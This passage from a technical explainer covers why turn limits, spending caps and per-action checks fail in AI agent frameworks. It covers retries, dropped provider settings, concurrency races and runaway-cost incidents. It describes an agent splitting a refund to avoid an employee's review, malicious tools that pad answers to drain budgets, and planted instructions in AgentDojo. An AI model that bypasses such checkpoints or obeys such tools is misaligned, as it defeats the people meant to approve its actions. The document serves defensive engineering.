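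Khan also proved safety properties for a mathematical model of the gate's core and found no difference between that model and the running code over 12 million operations. The work exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice, so even a program this small was hard to get right by ordinary testing.

SoundGate covers only tools that request permission from it. It also relies on retries keeping the same key. If the harness generates a new key for each retry, it treats the retry as a new action. It doesn't track totals, so the shop's $500 daily limit would still need a separate check.

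### A turn limit is not an action limit

Frameworks also let developers limit how long an agent runs, usually by capping the number of turns. A turn is one call to the model plus the tool calls in its reply, and a reply can contain several. If the shop allows ten turns and each reply contains eight refund calls, the agent can make 80 refunds of $90 each, or $7,200 in total, without exceeding the limit.

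The OpenAI Agents SDK limits the number of turns in a run with `max_turns`. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the loop executes the tool calls in a reply before it continues. OpenAI says the `MaxTurnsExceeded` error occurs when a run exceeds the permitted number of turns. The tool calls in the last permitted turn have therefore normally run by the time the error appears.

LangGraph counts workflow steps instead. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says the error often results from an infinite loop, and LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says the error exists to prevent such loops. One step can run several nodes in parallel, and a node can contain any code, so a limit on steps doesn't set a fixed limit on refunds.

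Two other frameworks document this. TanStack's *maxIterations* warns that the setting counts model turns, that one turn can produce many parallel tool calls, and that developers who want to limit tool calls should check before each one. According to Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, the framework compares its counters with their limits at the start of each turn, so tool calls from the previous turn always run to completion. It does this because a conversation with unanswered tool calls would be hard to resume. The counters also reset each time a program invokes the agent, so a shop that sets a ten-turn limit and invokes its agent once per customer message would allow ten new turns with every message.

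Reaching the limit can also make the results of completed work unavailable. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reports that the run ended after apparently completing some work and that the last tool result could no longer be retrieved. The user caught the error and tried one more round, which failed in the same way. If a shop's program responded to this error by restarting the task as though nothing had been done, it could pay the same customers again. An older LangChain guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, describes a better approach, in which the workflow checks how many steps remain and returns a result before the error occurs.

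A turn limit can still cap the number of actions if something limits the calls per turn. For instance, the agent supplied with τ-bench keeps only the first tool call of each reply, so ten turns would allow at most ten calls. Some model providers offer a setting that disables parallel calls, which would have the same effect if the provider receives it.

### Settings that never reach the provider

A framework that supports several model providers has to translate its settings into the form each provider expects. If the translation code omits a setting, the provider applies its default. The developer sees no error, because the framework accepted the setting and the provider received a valid request.

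*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues cost problems from the public issue trackers of agent frameworks. It places six of its 110 entries, from three frameworks, under this mechanism. The catalogue shows that the fault recurs in independent projects, but not how common it is, because Khan searched for reports of cost problems. The count of six is also approximate. Agreement was only moderate when a second person sorted the entries into the catalogue's eight groups (Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and this was not one of the two groups that the raters identified reliably.

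Suppose the shop limits each reply to 500 tokens to keep costs down, then switches to a provider that uses another name for that setting. If the framework still sends the old name and the new provider ignores names it does not recognise, replies can run to the new provider's own maximum. The shop's configuration file still declares the 500-token limit, but nothing enforces it now that the old provider is gone.

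A developer can catch a dropped limit by reading the request that leaves the machine, or by setting the limit very low. If a limit of five tokens still produces a full paragraph, the limit is not being applied. The test is worth repeating after each framework update or change of provider.

The route to a model can change its behaviour even when no setting is at fault. In Khan's measurements, Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined a consequential call with another call when accessed through the routing service OpenRouter. Through another provider, it did so in 8 percent of the usable runs that contained the consequential call, and on one task in 57 of 63. Khan could not determine whether the low figure was caused by the routing service's translation of the tool definitions or by some habit of the model. Testing an agent over one route therefore gives little indication of how many parallel calls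 to expect over the other.

### What maintainers document, and what they have fixed

LangGraph deliberately re-runs any code that comes before an approval in the same node each time the node resumes. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a forum contributor explains that "it's the contract". The thread recommends moving such code into an earlier node, or saving a marker that tells the node to skip work it has done. *Auto resuming challenges in langgraph* similarly advises putting consequential actions after the approval. It also notes that when one node asks for several approvals, LangGraph matches the answers to the questions by their order, so a developer has to keep that order stable. These rules are reasonable, but a developer can break any of them without getting an error message.

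LangChain has partly repaired how LangGraph handles parallel approvals. LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4* announced that a program can answer several pending approvals at once. Khan reports that the maintainers later merged a partial fix for single approvals and, in January 2026, closed three bugs that had sent answers to the wrong place. A maintainer's request for a general solution was still open in July, as was Khan's report that a crash at the wrong moment could make LangGraph repeat a completed action on some machines. Several developers had reproduced that fault, and three proposed fixes were pending.

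TanStack's *Multiple Interrupts* sets a stricter rule: a program that resolves several approvals together must approve, reject or cancel every one, or TanStack submits none of the answers. The rule doesn't affect a neighbouring call that never needed approval.

Khan quotes a maintainer of the OpenAI Agents SDK on how gracefully a run ends when it exceeds its turn limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

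### A hook before each call or a limit outside the loop

The check that TanStack recommends before each tool call is a hook, which is the developer's own code that the framework runs at a fixed point. Users of the OpenAI Agents SDK debated the idea in *Why Agents SDK needs a before tool call hook*. They discussed a spending check written as a tool that the model should call before it spends anything, and agreed that this is a mistake because the model should not be responsible for enforcing its own budget.

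They disagree about what should replace it. One recommends a budget check around each expensive tool, with a hard limit outside the loop on calls, tokens or dollars as a second safeguard. Another prefers guardrails, the SDK's term for checks that can halt a run, and posts an example that assumes a fixed cost of five cents. But the example attaches the check to the agent's input rather than to a tool, and the person who posted it asks whether a guardrail has access to what a particular tool will cost.

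A third participant objects that a hook would still check one call at a time, after the model has decided to act. They would sort actions by type, such as irreversible or expensive, and have the harness stop the agent between phases until something outside the loop lets it continue. This has an advantage, because a developer usually knows which tools are irreversible but often can't predict what a call will cost.

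The objection applies less to a hook than to the spending tool. A model might not call a tool, but the framework runs a hook before every call it dispatches, and the hook can check a running total. A stop between phases comes too late if the agent makes eight refunds within one phase. An outer limit is better for ending a run in which each call is harmless by itself, such as a loop of a thousand lookups, so a shop has reason to use one alongside a hook.

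A hook still runs before the tool starts, so it can't respond if an employee cancels the run a moment later. By then, the refund may already be running on a worker thread that nobody can stop. To prevent that refund, the shop has to check for cancellation inside the refund tool, immediately before the tool contacts the payment company.

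## Why do spending caps often act after the money is spent?

A shop's refund tool can check a refund before any money moves, because the request states the amount. The shop also pays for the agent's model calls, but nobody knows the exact price of a call until it ends, because model providers charge by the token for both the text they receive and the text the model generates. Billing systems can take even longer to report that price.

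### Alerts and two kinds of cap

An alert notifies someone that spending has passed a threshold or looks unusual, but that person still has to stop the spending. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, recommends alerts for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may be signs of an attack. Such alerts can catch misuse that stays under every cap, but attackers try to avoid setting them off. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

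A cap can stop spending, but how well it works depends on when a program compares the total with the cap. Suppose the program checks after each model call and refuses further calls once the total reaches *B*. The last permitted call starts while the total is below *B*, so if calls run one at a time and none costs more than *c*, the total ends below *B* + *c*. With a $10 cap and calls that cost up to 40 cents, the shop spends less than $10.40.

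An agent can overshoot its cap by more as a run gets longer, because each call usually resends the whole conversation. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an estimate from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, that the cost per turn rises from about a tenth of a cent on the first turn to about 50 cents by turn 100. Single calls can be much larger than that. In one case that Khan collected for *Token Budgets*, a framework component that observes the agent's work used up to two million tokens in one model call.

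If a cap relies on billing data that arrives after a delay *d*, an agent that spends at a rate *r* will exceed the cap by about *r* × *d*. The same delay therefore does more damage when spending is faster. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000, or about $180 an hour. A cap using day-old data would have let them overspend by roughly $4,300, but a low cap would still have saved most of the money. Help Net Security reports that someone with stolen keys spent nearly a million dollars in under eight hours, or about $2,000 a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would have let through some $20,000 beyond the cap, and day-old data would have arrived after the whole sum was gone.

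A cap checked before each call can keep total spending within a limit *B* only if the program has an upper bound *q* on the next call's cost. The program permits the call if the total so far plus *q* is at most *B*, and sets *q* aside so that no other call can use it (a reservation). When the call ends, the program replaces *q* with the actual cost (settlement).

A spending check that runs before each call can still catch an overspend too late if it considers only past spending. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal sends about 200 billion tokens a day to AI models. The gateway checks the spending policy before it forwards a request, but records the cost only when the response ends. Unless the policy also accounts for the cost of the new request, that request can take the total over the budget, just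 as it could if the check ran after each call. PayPal also introduces new budgets in shadow mode, in which the gateway logs requests that exceed the budget but lets them through. This keeps a mistake in a new policy from cutting off the whole company, but the budget is not enforced until the trial ends.

### Why a model call has no price until it ends

A program can count the input tokens before it sends a request, but not the output tokens, because the reply may end at any point up to its maximum length. Ye and Tan note that providers report total usage only after generation finishes, even when they stream the reply as the model writes it, although some now supply running counts. They would like providers to let programs stop a reply when the budget runs out and keep the part already written.

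Ye and Tan's own framework works around this gap. An Agent Contract specifies an agent's inputs, required outputs, permitted tools, resource budgets, duration, success criteria and stopping conditions. The agent's prompts include its remaining budget, and a monitor outside the model adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent once a budget is used up. Ye and Tan acknowledge that the monitor can block later calls but can't prevent a single call from exceeding the budget.

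The framework was tested on 50 research topics with three agents working in sequence. In one trial, the monitor halted a runaway agent only after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40 percent more than its budget of 40,000. The paper's claim of zero "conservation violations" is consistent with this overrun, because a violation means that the budgets assigned to the agents added up to more than the total, not that an agent exceeded its own budget.

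In another experiment, agents attempted 70 programming problems with and without a contract. Average use was 90 percent lower with the contract, at 3,461 tokens instead of 34,606, but enforcement of the 50,000-token budget can't have caused this. A single run that reached 50,000 tokens would have made the variance at least 31 million, and the reported variance is 10.1 million. The runs under contract also had a maximum of three rounds of revision instead of six, and prompts that stated the remaining budget. Those differences must account for the reduction. The number of model calls only halved, so the agents also used far fewer tokens per call, and knowing the budget may well have contributed to that. Agents solved 52.9 percent of the problems with the contract and 60.0 percent without it. The difference was not statistically significant, though 70 problems are too few to rule out a real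 decline.

Khan compared early and late checks using an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent cap. Three frameworks limited only the number of steps or turns, and all 30 runs on each went over the cap. Two other systems tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call returned, and they also went over in 30 of 30 runs. Khan's own library, which reserves an upper bound on the cost before each call, never went over. The model always chose the most probable token, so the 30 repetitions were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation per design. Another 160 runs with more random settings are better evidence, and in those the library never exceeded a cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

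A four-line Python counter did equally well when it used the same estimate of each call's cost. A version of the counter with a cruder estimate overspent because it reserved too little. The estimate therefore matters more than the library, and a safe estimate is usually higher than the call's actual cost.

It is harder to find an upper bound on cost for models that reason at length before they answer. According to Khan, some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the maximum output setting does not limit, so a reservation based on that setting can be too small. Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit for these models. The low-maximum test for dropped settings also works here if the shop asks a hard question and checks the bill instead of the visible reply.

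### An accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarizes a case from a later edition of the Mandiant report. An accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, and no attacker was involved. Citing the same report, Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent was reconciling a financial-services company's ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value. A formatting tool failed on the value, and the agent kept trying to correct the record.

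Each call cost about $3.30 on average, so a $500 cap checked before each call would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds at a steady pace. A cap checked after each call would have let through one more call. If the cap had relied on billing data ten minutes old, the agent would have spent about $8,300 beyond it, and with data an hour old it would have spent everything.

The figure of 150 calls assumes that every call costs the same. If the agent carried a growing history from one call to the next, the early calls cost less. If the cost of each call rose in proportion to the number of calls so far, the total would grow with the square of that number, and the agent would have reached $500 after about 1,500 calls, or six minutes. The money at risk is the same in both cases, but the agent would have had ten times as many opportunities to disturb the ledger.

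Help Net Security does not say whether the company had declared a cap. Churchill infers from the outcome that a ceiling was missing, but a budget that only sent notices, or one that relied on hourly billing data, would have led to the same bill. The case is good evidence of how fast an agent can spend, but it doesn't establish which kind of limit failed, if there was one.

### What cloud and provider budgets can stop

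Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, reports that a Google Cloud customer was billed $18,000 despite a declared budget of $7 and a declared spending cap of $1,400, after an attacker found a forgotten public key and sent 60,000 requests. The requests cost about 30 cents each on average, so a cap checked after every request should have stopped the attacker close to $1,400, but the bill was almost thirteen times that. A cap that counts spending late could produce this result, but so could one that only sends notifications, and we can't tell from the amounts alone which it was.

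Providers use the word "budget" for controls that act at different moments. InfoQ (2026), in advice to teams that give agents credentials for Amazon's cloud, says that every budget-based control works "at invoice time". Khan recommends budget actions for agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, because they revoke access automatically when spending passes a threshold. The two descriptions are compatible because revoking access blocks only later calls. If billing data triggers the revocation, the agent has already spent an amount equal to its rate of spending multiplied by the delay in that data. Khan adds that such a budget can't set separate limits for the agents within one session or cover several providers.

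To work out how much it could overspend, a shop needs to know how long a charge takes to appear in the budget for the exact service it uses. The provider's current documentation should state this delay, and the shop can also measure it with a call of known cost. The shop should then test whether the next call fails once the budget is exceeded.

Some provider controls act in time. The maximum output setting limits the length of each response while the model is generating it, but not the number of calls. ATXP, a payment service for agents, rejects requests once an agent's prepaid wallet is empty. Khan classes this as late because the request has already left the agent. But a rejected request costs nothing if it never reaches the provider, so the rejection comes early enough for a spending limit.

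InfoQ recommends controls that don't depend on cost data. Each agent gets its own cloud account, with a policy that blocks large machines and any models the agent doesn't need. The policy can act immediately because each request specifies the machine or model. Separate alerts report when the agent starts a machine or calls a model. These arrive earlier than a bill would, but someone still has to respond to them. The policy reduces the rate of spending but doesn't cap the total, so an agent could still spend a great deal on small machines and permitted models.

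### The Token Budgets catalogue

Khan's *Token Budgets* is the broadest collection of budget overruns so far. Khan selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Each project also had to offer a setting for budgets, costs or token limits, or have a user-filed report with runaway cost in its title. Khan then searched the projects' issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 recorded candidates. Each of the 110 includes a stated loss or multiplication of tokens, a specific mechanism, or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

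The 110 entries come from 21 projects. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun with reproducible symptoms. In another 28, maintainers acknowledge that a budget control is missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for such a control and five are borderline. The clusters below cover all 110 entries, so their counts include entries that are not confirmed incidents.

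| Cluster | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Cost observability (missing or wrong cost figures) | 22 | 9 |
| Context amplification (input that keeps growing) | 13 | 7 |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents at once | 11 | 6 |
| Silently dropped provider settings | 6 | 3 |
| Extra cost from images and other media | 6 | 2 |

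A cap helps most with retry loops, because each attempt costs little and only the total is harmful. The second cluster is a problem for caps themselves, because a cap that receives too low a figure for each call will permit too many calls, even if it checks before every one. Khan cites four reports from the issue tracker of Pydantic AI, an agent framework, in which the provider's usage figures were incomplete.

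A second person independently labelled the entries as "fixed bug", "unfixed bug", "maintainer statement" or "feature request", and the two raters agreed on 89 percent of the labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.84). The count of 63 confirmed incidents comes from a different grouping. In the raters' scheme, 82 entries have one of the two bug labels, and Khan notes that no single column of the published data reproduces the 63. The high agreement therefore supports the claim that these reports concern budget problems more than it supports the exact number of confirmed incidents.

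The raters agreed much less on the clusters. They reliably recognized only two, cost observability (kappa of 0.78) and extra cost from media (0.65). Another pair of raters could easily reverse the order of the first two rows.

As with dropped settings, the catalogue shows that these overruns recur, but not how common they are. Khan chose the projects partly because they had reports of the problem, and nobody knows how many runs went well. The catalogue also omits products without a public issue tracker. As a check, Khan read 186 issues from 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to cost problems and found qualifying reports in 12 of the projects. This makes it less likely that the search terms created the pattern. But one person did all the classification, often from a title and first comment, and a single report is enough for a project to count as affected.

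Khan also found no case where someone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. This is weak evidence of how well caps work, because people rarely file bug reports about losses that didn't happen. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, far below the bills reported in the press. Most losses may be small, or companies with large ones may not discuss them in public.

### A cap on model spending does not undo actions

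A cap on the agent's running costs limits its token use, but the damage it does may be unrelated to how many tokens it uses. Suppose the shop allows its agent $5 a day for model calls at two cents each. The agent can make 250 calls, and if each one requests a $90 refund, it can pay out $22,500 within its budget. The shop needs to total model spending and refunds separately, with a limit on each.

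Stopping the model also does not undo what the agent has already done. A rented cloud machine that the agent started keeps running and costing money after the last model call. In the accounting case, a $500 cap would have saved most of the $50,000, but the first 150 calls might already have disturbed some transactions. According to Churchill, the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and refusing later calls would not have reversed anything it had written there.

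Like a turn limit, a spending cap can lead to a second payment if it stops the agent halfway through a task. For example, the agent might pay a refund but reach its budget before it marks the complaint as settled. The refund tool could avoid this by recording the payment itself, so that the record doesn't depend on another model call.

### Attacks that use up the budget

An attacker can increase an agent's costs without stealing a key. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied malicious tools that the operator has already allowed the agent to use. Such a tool returns a plausible answer padded with useless text and suggests another check. The harness keeps the answer in the conversation, so the operator pays for the padding again with every later call. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each answer adds *T*, then *N* calls process this many input tokens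 in total:

*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers of 2,000 tokens each, ten calls process 100,000 tokens and a hundred calls process ten million. Token use grows the same way in legitimate work, so the attack is hard to recognize from any single request.

In tests on six families of models, 51 of 69 attack sessions with known prices cost more than ten cents. The most expensive cost $3.40, while no ordinary session cost more than 2.5 cents. These are small sums, but one agent may handle thousands of sessions.

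Zhang and colleagues put their defence in the program that runs the agent, just before a tool's answer goes back to the model. It limits the size of the prompt, the growth of the conversation, the opportunities for further calls and the total spent. In replays, it contained all 41 recurring attacks under each of three settings. But the replays used recorded attacks, which can't react to a new defence. One of the six attack types in the study adjusts its answers to stay below the limit it detects, so a live version would be a harder test.

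Even when total spending is capped, an attacker can still use up the budget and stop the task. If all of a shop's conversations share one daily budget, a single malicious tool could shut down the agent for every customer. A separate cap for each conversation would confine the damage to that conversation, but a tight cap also stops legitimate work. On 24 legitimate tasks with one model, agents succeeded in 13 under a fixed cap of ten cents and in 22 when the program authorized more spending as the task progressed.

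Simpler tests don't show this trade-off. Forcepoint, a security company, simulated a research agent whose poisoned source kept suggesting new topics. SC Media reports that when the agent's only limit was the demonstration's cap of 500 calls, it made all 500, at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic stop, it made one call for two cents. The added controls saved money, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agent could still have completed a legitimate research task.

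A program that grants more money for more progress needs evidence of progress that an attacker can't fake. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose taking that evidence from business records. Their system divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each a one-time token budget. It ignores the agent's claim to be done and counts a subtask as finished only after checking a source such as the order database. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew the budget. An interrupted subtask can draw on a shared recovery pool, which is also finite and can't be refilled during the task.

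All model calls pass through a gateway, which counts the input, adds the maximum output and reserves the sum before sending the request. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, the total can't exceed the budgets plus the recovery pool, whatever the malicious tool returns. Chen and colleagues report that the system limited total consumption in their attack experiments and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. The first result follows from the arithmetic, so the second is more informative. Both results depend on the design's assumptions that providers enforce their maximum output lengths and that the agent can't bypass the gateway.

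## How can actions that each pass the check exceed the total?

A check that examines one refund at a time cannot keep the shop's agent within $500 a day. A check on the daily total can also fail if its figure is out of date or if several agents each have a separate total. Refunds that all pass can still exceed the limit together in four ways: the agent splits a large refund into small ones, the harness repeats a refund whose reply was lost, several workers check the total at the same moment, or an agent gives each of its helpers a copy of the whole allowance.

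### Division

Suppose a customer asks for a $400 refund, and the refund tool rejects it because the maximum is $100. The agent then requests four refunds of $100, and the tool pays them all. The $500 daily limit doesn't stop them, because they total only $400. If the shop set the $100 maximum so that an employee would decide on larger claims, the agent has bypassed the employee without breaking either limit.

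To catch this, the tool has to add up the refunds for each order and compare the sum with $100. It already receives the order number with every call, so it only needs a record of earlier refunds under that number. But the agent could also spread refunds over several of a customer's orders, and catching that would take a sum per customer. The shop therefore has to decide first what the limit applies to, such as an order or a customer.

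Purchases that are each permitted can together exceed a daily limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) compares this with the law on structuring, the practice of dividing a large transaction to stay below a reporting threshold. That law prohibits the series, not any single transaction. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, includes a scenario in which an attacker tries to get a large transfer split to stay below such a threshold.

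Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about the rules that authorize payments in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents. Because the rules apply to single transactions, an agent can spend more than intended by repeating, splitting or timing payments, and colluding agents can spread payments across their identities. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues apply this conclusion to every kind of rule they review, which is too broad because one of their categories includes limits on cumulative spending. The conclusion does hold for rules that check only the recipient and amount of each payment.

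### Many agents without a shared total

The same problem can arise when many agents each keep to their own limit, even if no one splits an action into smaller ones. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate. The company tolerated $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure is the part of a purchase's value that it could not recover.

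The simulated day had 1,000 time steps. For 50 of them, an alert about rising prices made each agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase. The settings imply about 125 proposals during the alert and 24 in the rest of the day. In one version of the simulation, software checked each order only against the agent's own limits. In the other, it also kept a ledger for the whole company, charged each order to the ledger before placing it, and refused any order that would take the ledger's total past $250,000.

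Checks on single orders approved every purchase, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, with an average exposure of 2.4 times the tolerance. With the ledger, the company stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs, though the true rate of exceeding it could plausibly be as high as 1.3 percent. Exposure with the ledger averaged 0.48 times the tolerance because the ledger charged a cautious 52 percent of each order's value, while the average loss was 25 percent.

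Without the ledger, the excess grew with the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, 200 reached 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 reached 48 times. Those figures are almost exactly proportional to the number of agents, as expected when the tolerance stays fixed and every agent behaves alike. The figure of 48 therefore depends on the choice of 1,000 agents and does not measure what real companies risk. The results do show that lowering each agent's limit offers no lasting protection if the company keeps adding agents.

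Mohammadi also simulated attackers who split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the per-order limit. The checks on single orders let the whole sum through. The ledger let through $459,000 however small the orders were, because it counted their value against the budget, not their number. But when Mohammadi spread an attack over three budget periods, the ledger let 72 percent of it through because the budget reset each period. A daily limit has the same weakness, since the shop's agent can pay $500 just before midnight and $500 just after.

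The ledger's perfect record depends on correct charges. When it charged half the proper amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32 percent of runs. When the alert also cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75 to 25 percent, the company exceeded its tolerance in 59 percent of runs. Refunds are easier to charge correctly, since the shop knows the amount and can assume that none of it is recoverable.

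The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents act alike. To test this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in what the agents read as they work. For 35 planted instructions, agents with different tasks took the same outside action in 84 percent of runs on average. This is good evidence that agents reading the same hostile text will often respond alike. It is weaker evidence about ordinary market news, which an agent has no instruction to act on.

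### Repetition

Suppose the payment company pays an $80 refund, but its reply gets lost. After waiting for a reply, the harness sends the request again. The payment company treats the repeat as a new refund and pays another $80. If three replies get lost before one arrives, the customer receives $320, although every request was under $100.

When several layers of software each retry, their attempts multiply. If the model writes three tool calls because it keeps getting an error, the harness makes three requests for each tool call, and the network library tries each request three times, the payment company could receive 27 requests and pay $2,160.

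Lost replies can also make the daily total wrong. If the refund tool records a refund only when it receives a reply, its record shows $80 after the shop has paid $320. While no replies arrive, the recorded total doesn't rise, so the $500 check won't block any refunds.

The tool can avoid this by recording each attempt before sending it. It would then refuse the seventh attempt, and the shop would lose at most $480. The recorded total will be too high if the request was lost rather than the reply, because no money moved. The tool can't tell which was lost, since it receives nothing in either case. But a total that is too high only makes the shop refuse refunds it could afford, whereas one that is too low lets it overpay. Counting attempts limits repeated refunds, but preventing them requires an idempotency key that the payment company checks.

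### Concurrency

Suppose the shop has paid $460 in refunds today, and three workers are each about to refund $40 to a different customer. Each reads the current figure, calculates that its refund would bring the total to exactly the $500 limit, and approves. The shop pays another $120 and ends the day at $580. Each worker added correctly, but the figure it used went out of date when the others approved their refunds.

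The excess has an upper bound. Let *B* be the budget, *c* the per-call limit and *n* the number of workers, each with at most one refund in flight, meaning that it has read the total but not yet recorded the payment. Of all the refunds that the workers approve that day, take the one whose worker was the last to read the total, and call its amount *a*. That worker found *S*, and it approved because *S* + *a* was at most *B*. For every other refund, a worker had already read the total by then, so each of those refunds was either part of *S* or still in flight with one of the other *n* − 1 workers, and none was larger than *c*. The final total *T* therefore satisfies

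*T* ≤ *S* + *a* + (*n* − 1)*c* ≤ *B* + (*n* − 1)*c*

A single worker handling one refund at a time can't exceed the budget. Three workers with a $100 limit can bring the total to $700, for example if it is $400 when each of them approves a full $100. Fifty workers can bring it to $5,400. The possible excess depends on the number of refunds being processed at once, so one agent that issues eight refunds simultaneously can exceed the budget by as much as eight workers can.

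The bound also depends on every payment adding its own amount to the record. This fails under a common programming mistake, in which each worker calculates a new total from the figure it read and writes that total back. In the example, all three workers would write $500, and the record would omit $80. If three workers issued $40 refunds simultaneously in this way from the start of the day, the record would rise by $40 each time the shop paid $120. When the check began to refuse refunds, the record would show $480, but the shop would have paid $1,440.

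Testing can easily miss this fault because it appears only when refunds overlap near the limit. The system can prevent it by checking the total and reserving the amount in one step that no other worker can interrupt.

### Three sub-agents under one cap

In *Token Budgets*, Khan reproduced the fault with three sub-agents making model calls under a shared cap of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23 thousandths. In the version without synchronisation, each sub-agent checked the shared counter before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 thousandths.

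The other versions reserved an estimated 31 units before each call. Some used one shared counter with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check and change the counter. Others split the cap into three equal parts beforehand.

| Version | Cap | Calls admitted per run | Average spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
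| Python, shared counter, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared counter, lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With the cap at 60, the three disciplined versions never went over it, but they are not equally good evidence. The split budget gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the estimate for one call, so it admitted no calls. The run with a cap of 100 shows that splitting can also let work through. The locked Rust version had a much shorter prompt and used one unit per call, so its three calls could not have reached 60 even without a lock. The evidence that the lock worked is that it admitted one call and refused two.

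As in Khan's test with the retry loop, 30 nearly identical repetitions provide little more evidence than one, and Khan presents them as a demonstration of the mechanism. When Khan varied the cap, the version without a lock exceeded it only at caps below 69, so a developer who tested that version with a high cap would find nothing wrong.

### What a type system adds to a lock

A locked counter kept the total within the cap, but the lock works only if every part of the program that spends money uses it. A developer who adds a sub-agent a year later can forget to use the lock, and the program will still run.

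Khan's library makes this mistake harder by using the ownership rules of the programming language Rust. Code cannot copy the budget. A program that gives its budget to a sub-agent can no longer use it, and when a program splits a budget, two smaller ones replace the original. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that breaks these rules. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty program, and the compiler rejected all of them. One gave two sub-agents the same budget, one tried to copy it, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it.

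The type system therefore protects against forgetfulness but does not make the cap tighter, because that still depends on the estimate for each call. The protection also applies only within one running program. None of the 21 projects in Khan's incident catalogue is written in Rust.

In a trial with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, four concurrent sub-agents shared a pool that held the session's budget and spent four cents under a five-cent cap. Khan notes that the library's pool uses a lock internally. Developers using the pool therefore did not have to write the locking code themselves.

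### When the agent does the checking

The time between a check and an action is much longer if the model does the checking. Suppose the agent calls one tool to read the day's total, processes the result, and then calls a second tool to pay. Another agent can make a refund before the model finishes writing the second call.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied check-then-act races of this kind in *Mind the Gap*. They examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls, such as reading a calendar and then adding a meeting. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in the meantime.

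Three defences were tested on an agent running GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for pairs of tools GPT-4o had labelled as risky detected 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences the agent produced. Combining two tools into one, so that the model did not have to write a second call between them, worked much better. In tests with a workplace chat service, this shortened the average interval between the two tools' actions from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

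With all three defences, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, and the interval fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The drop from 12 to 8 percent is about three tasks out of 66, too few to show that the defences caused it. The 12 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans, because it equals only about eight tasks. The monitor would also flag about eight if it recognised 14 percent of the 55, so the figure may count only the vulnerabilities that the monitor found.

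The shorter interval is the more useful result, but it doesn't remove the race. If refunds arrive at random, once a minute on average, the chance that another starts within the interval falls from about 2.9 percent to 0.13 percent. An attacker who sends many requests at once can still get one to start within an interval of 0.08 seconds. Combining the tools helps the shop mainly because it moves the check from the model into code, where a developer can lock the total until the refund is recorded.

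There is still little research on these races in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and finds only two whose main subject is a check-then-act race. Rashidi also describes a flaw, since fixed, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Older versions could run code from an unfamiliar project before the user had answered whether to trust it. Rashidi treats this as the same kind of race, though it differs slightly from the shop's case. The shop's check finishes and then goes out of date, whereas Claude Code could start the action before the check had finished.

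### Delegation

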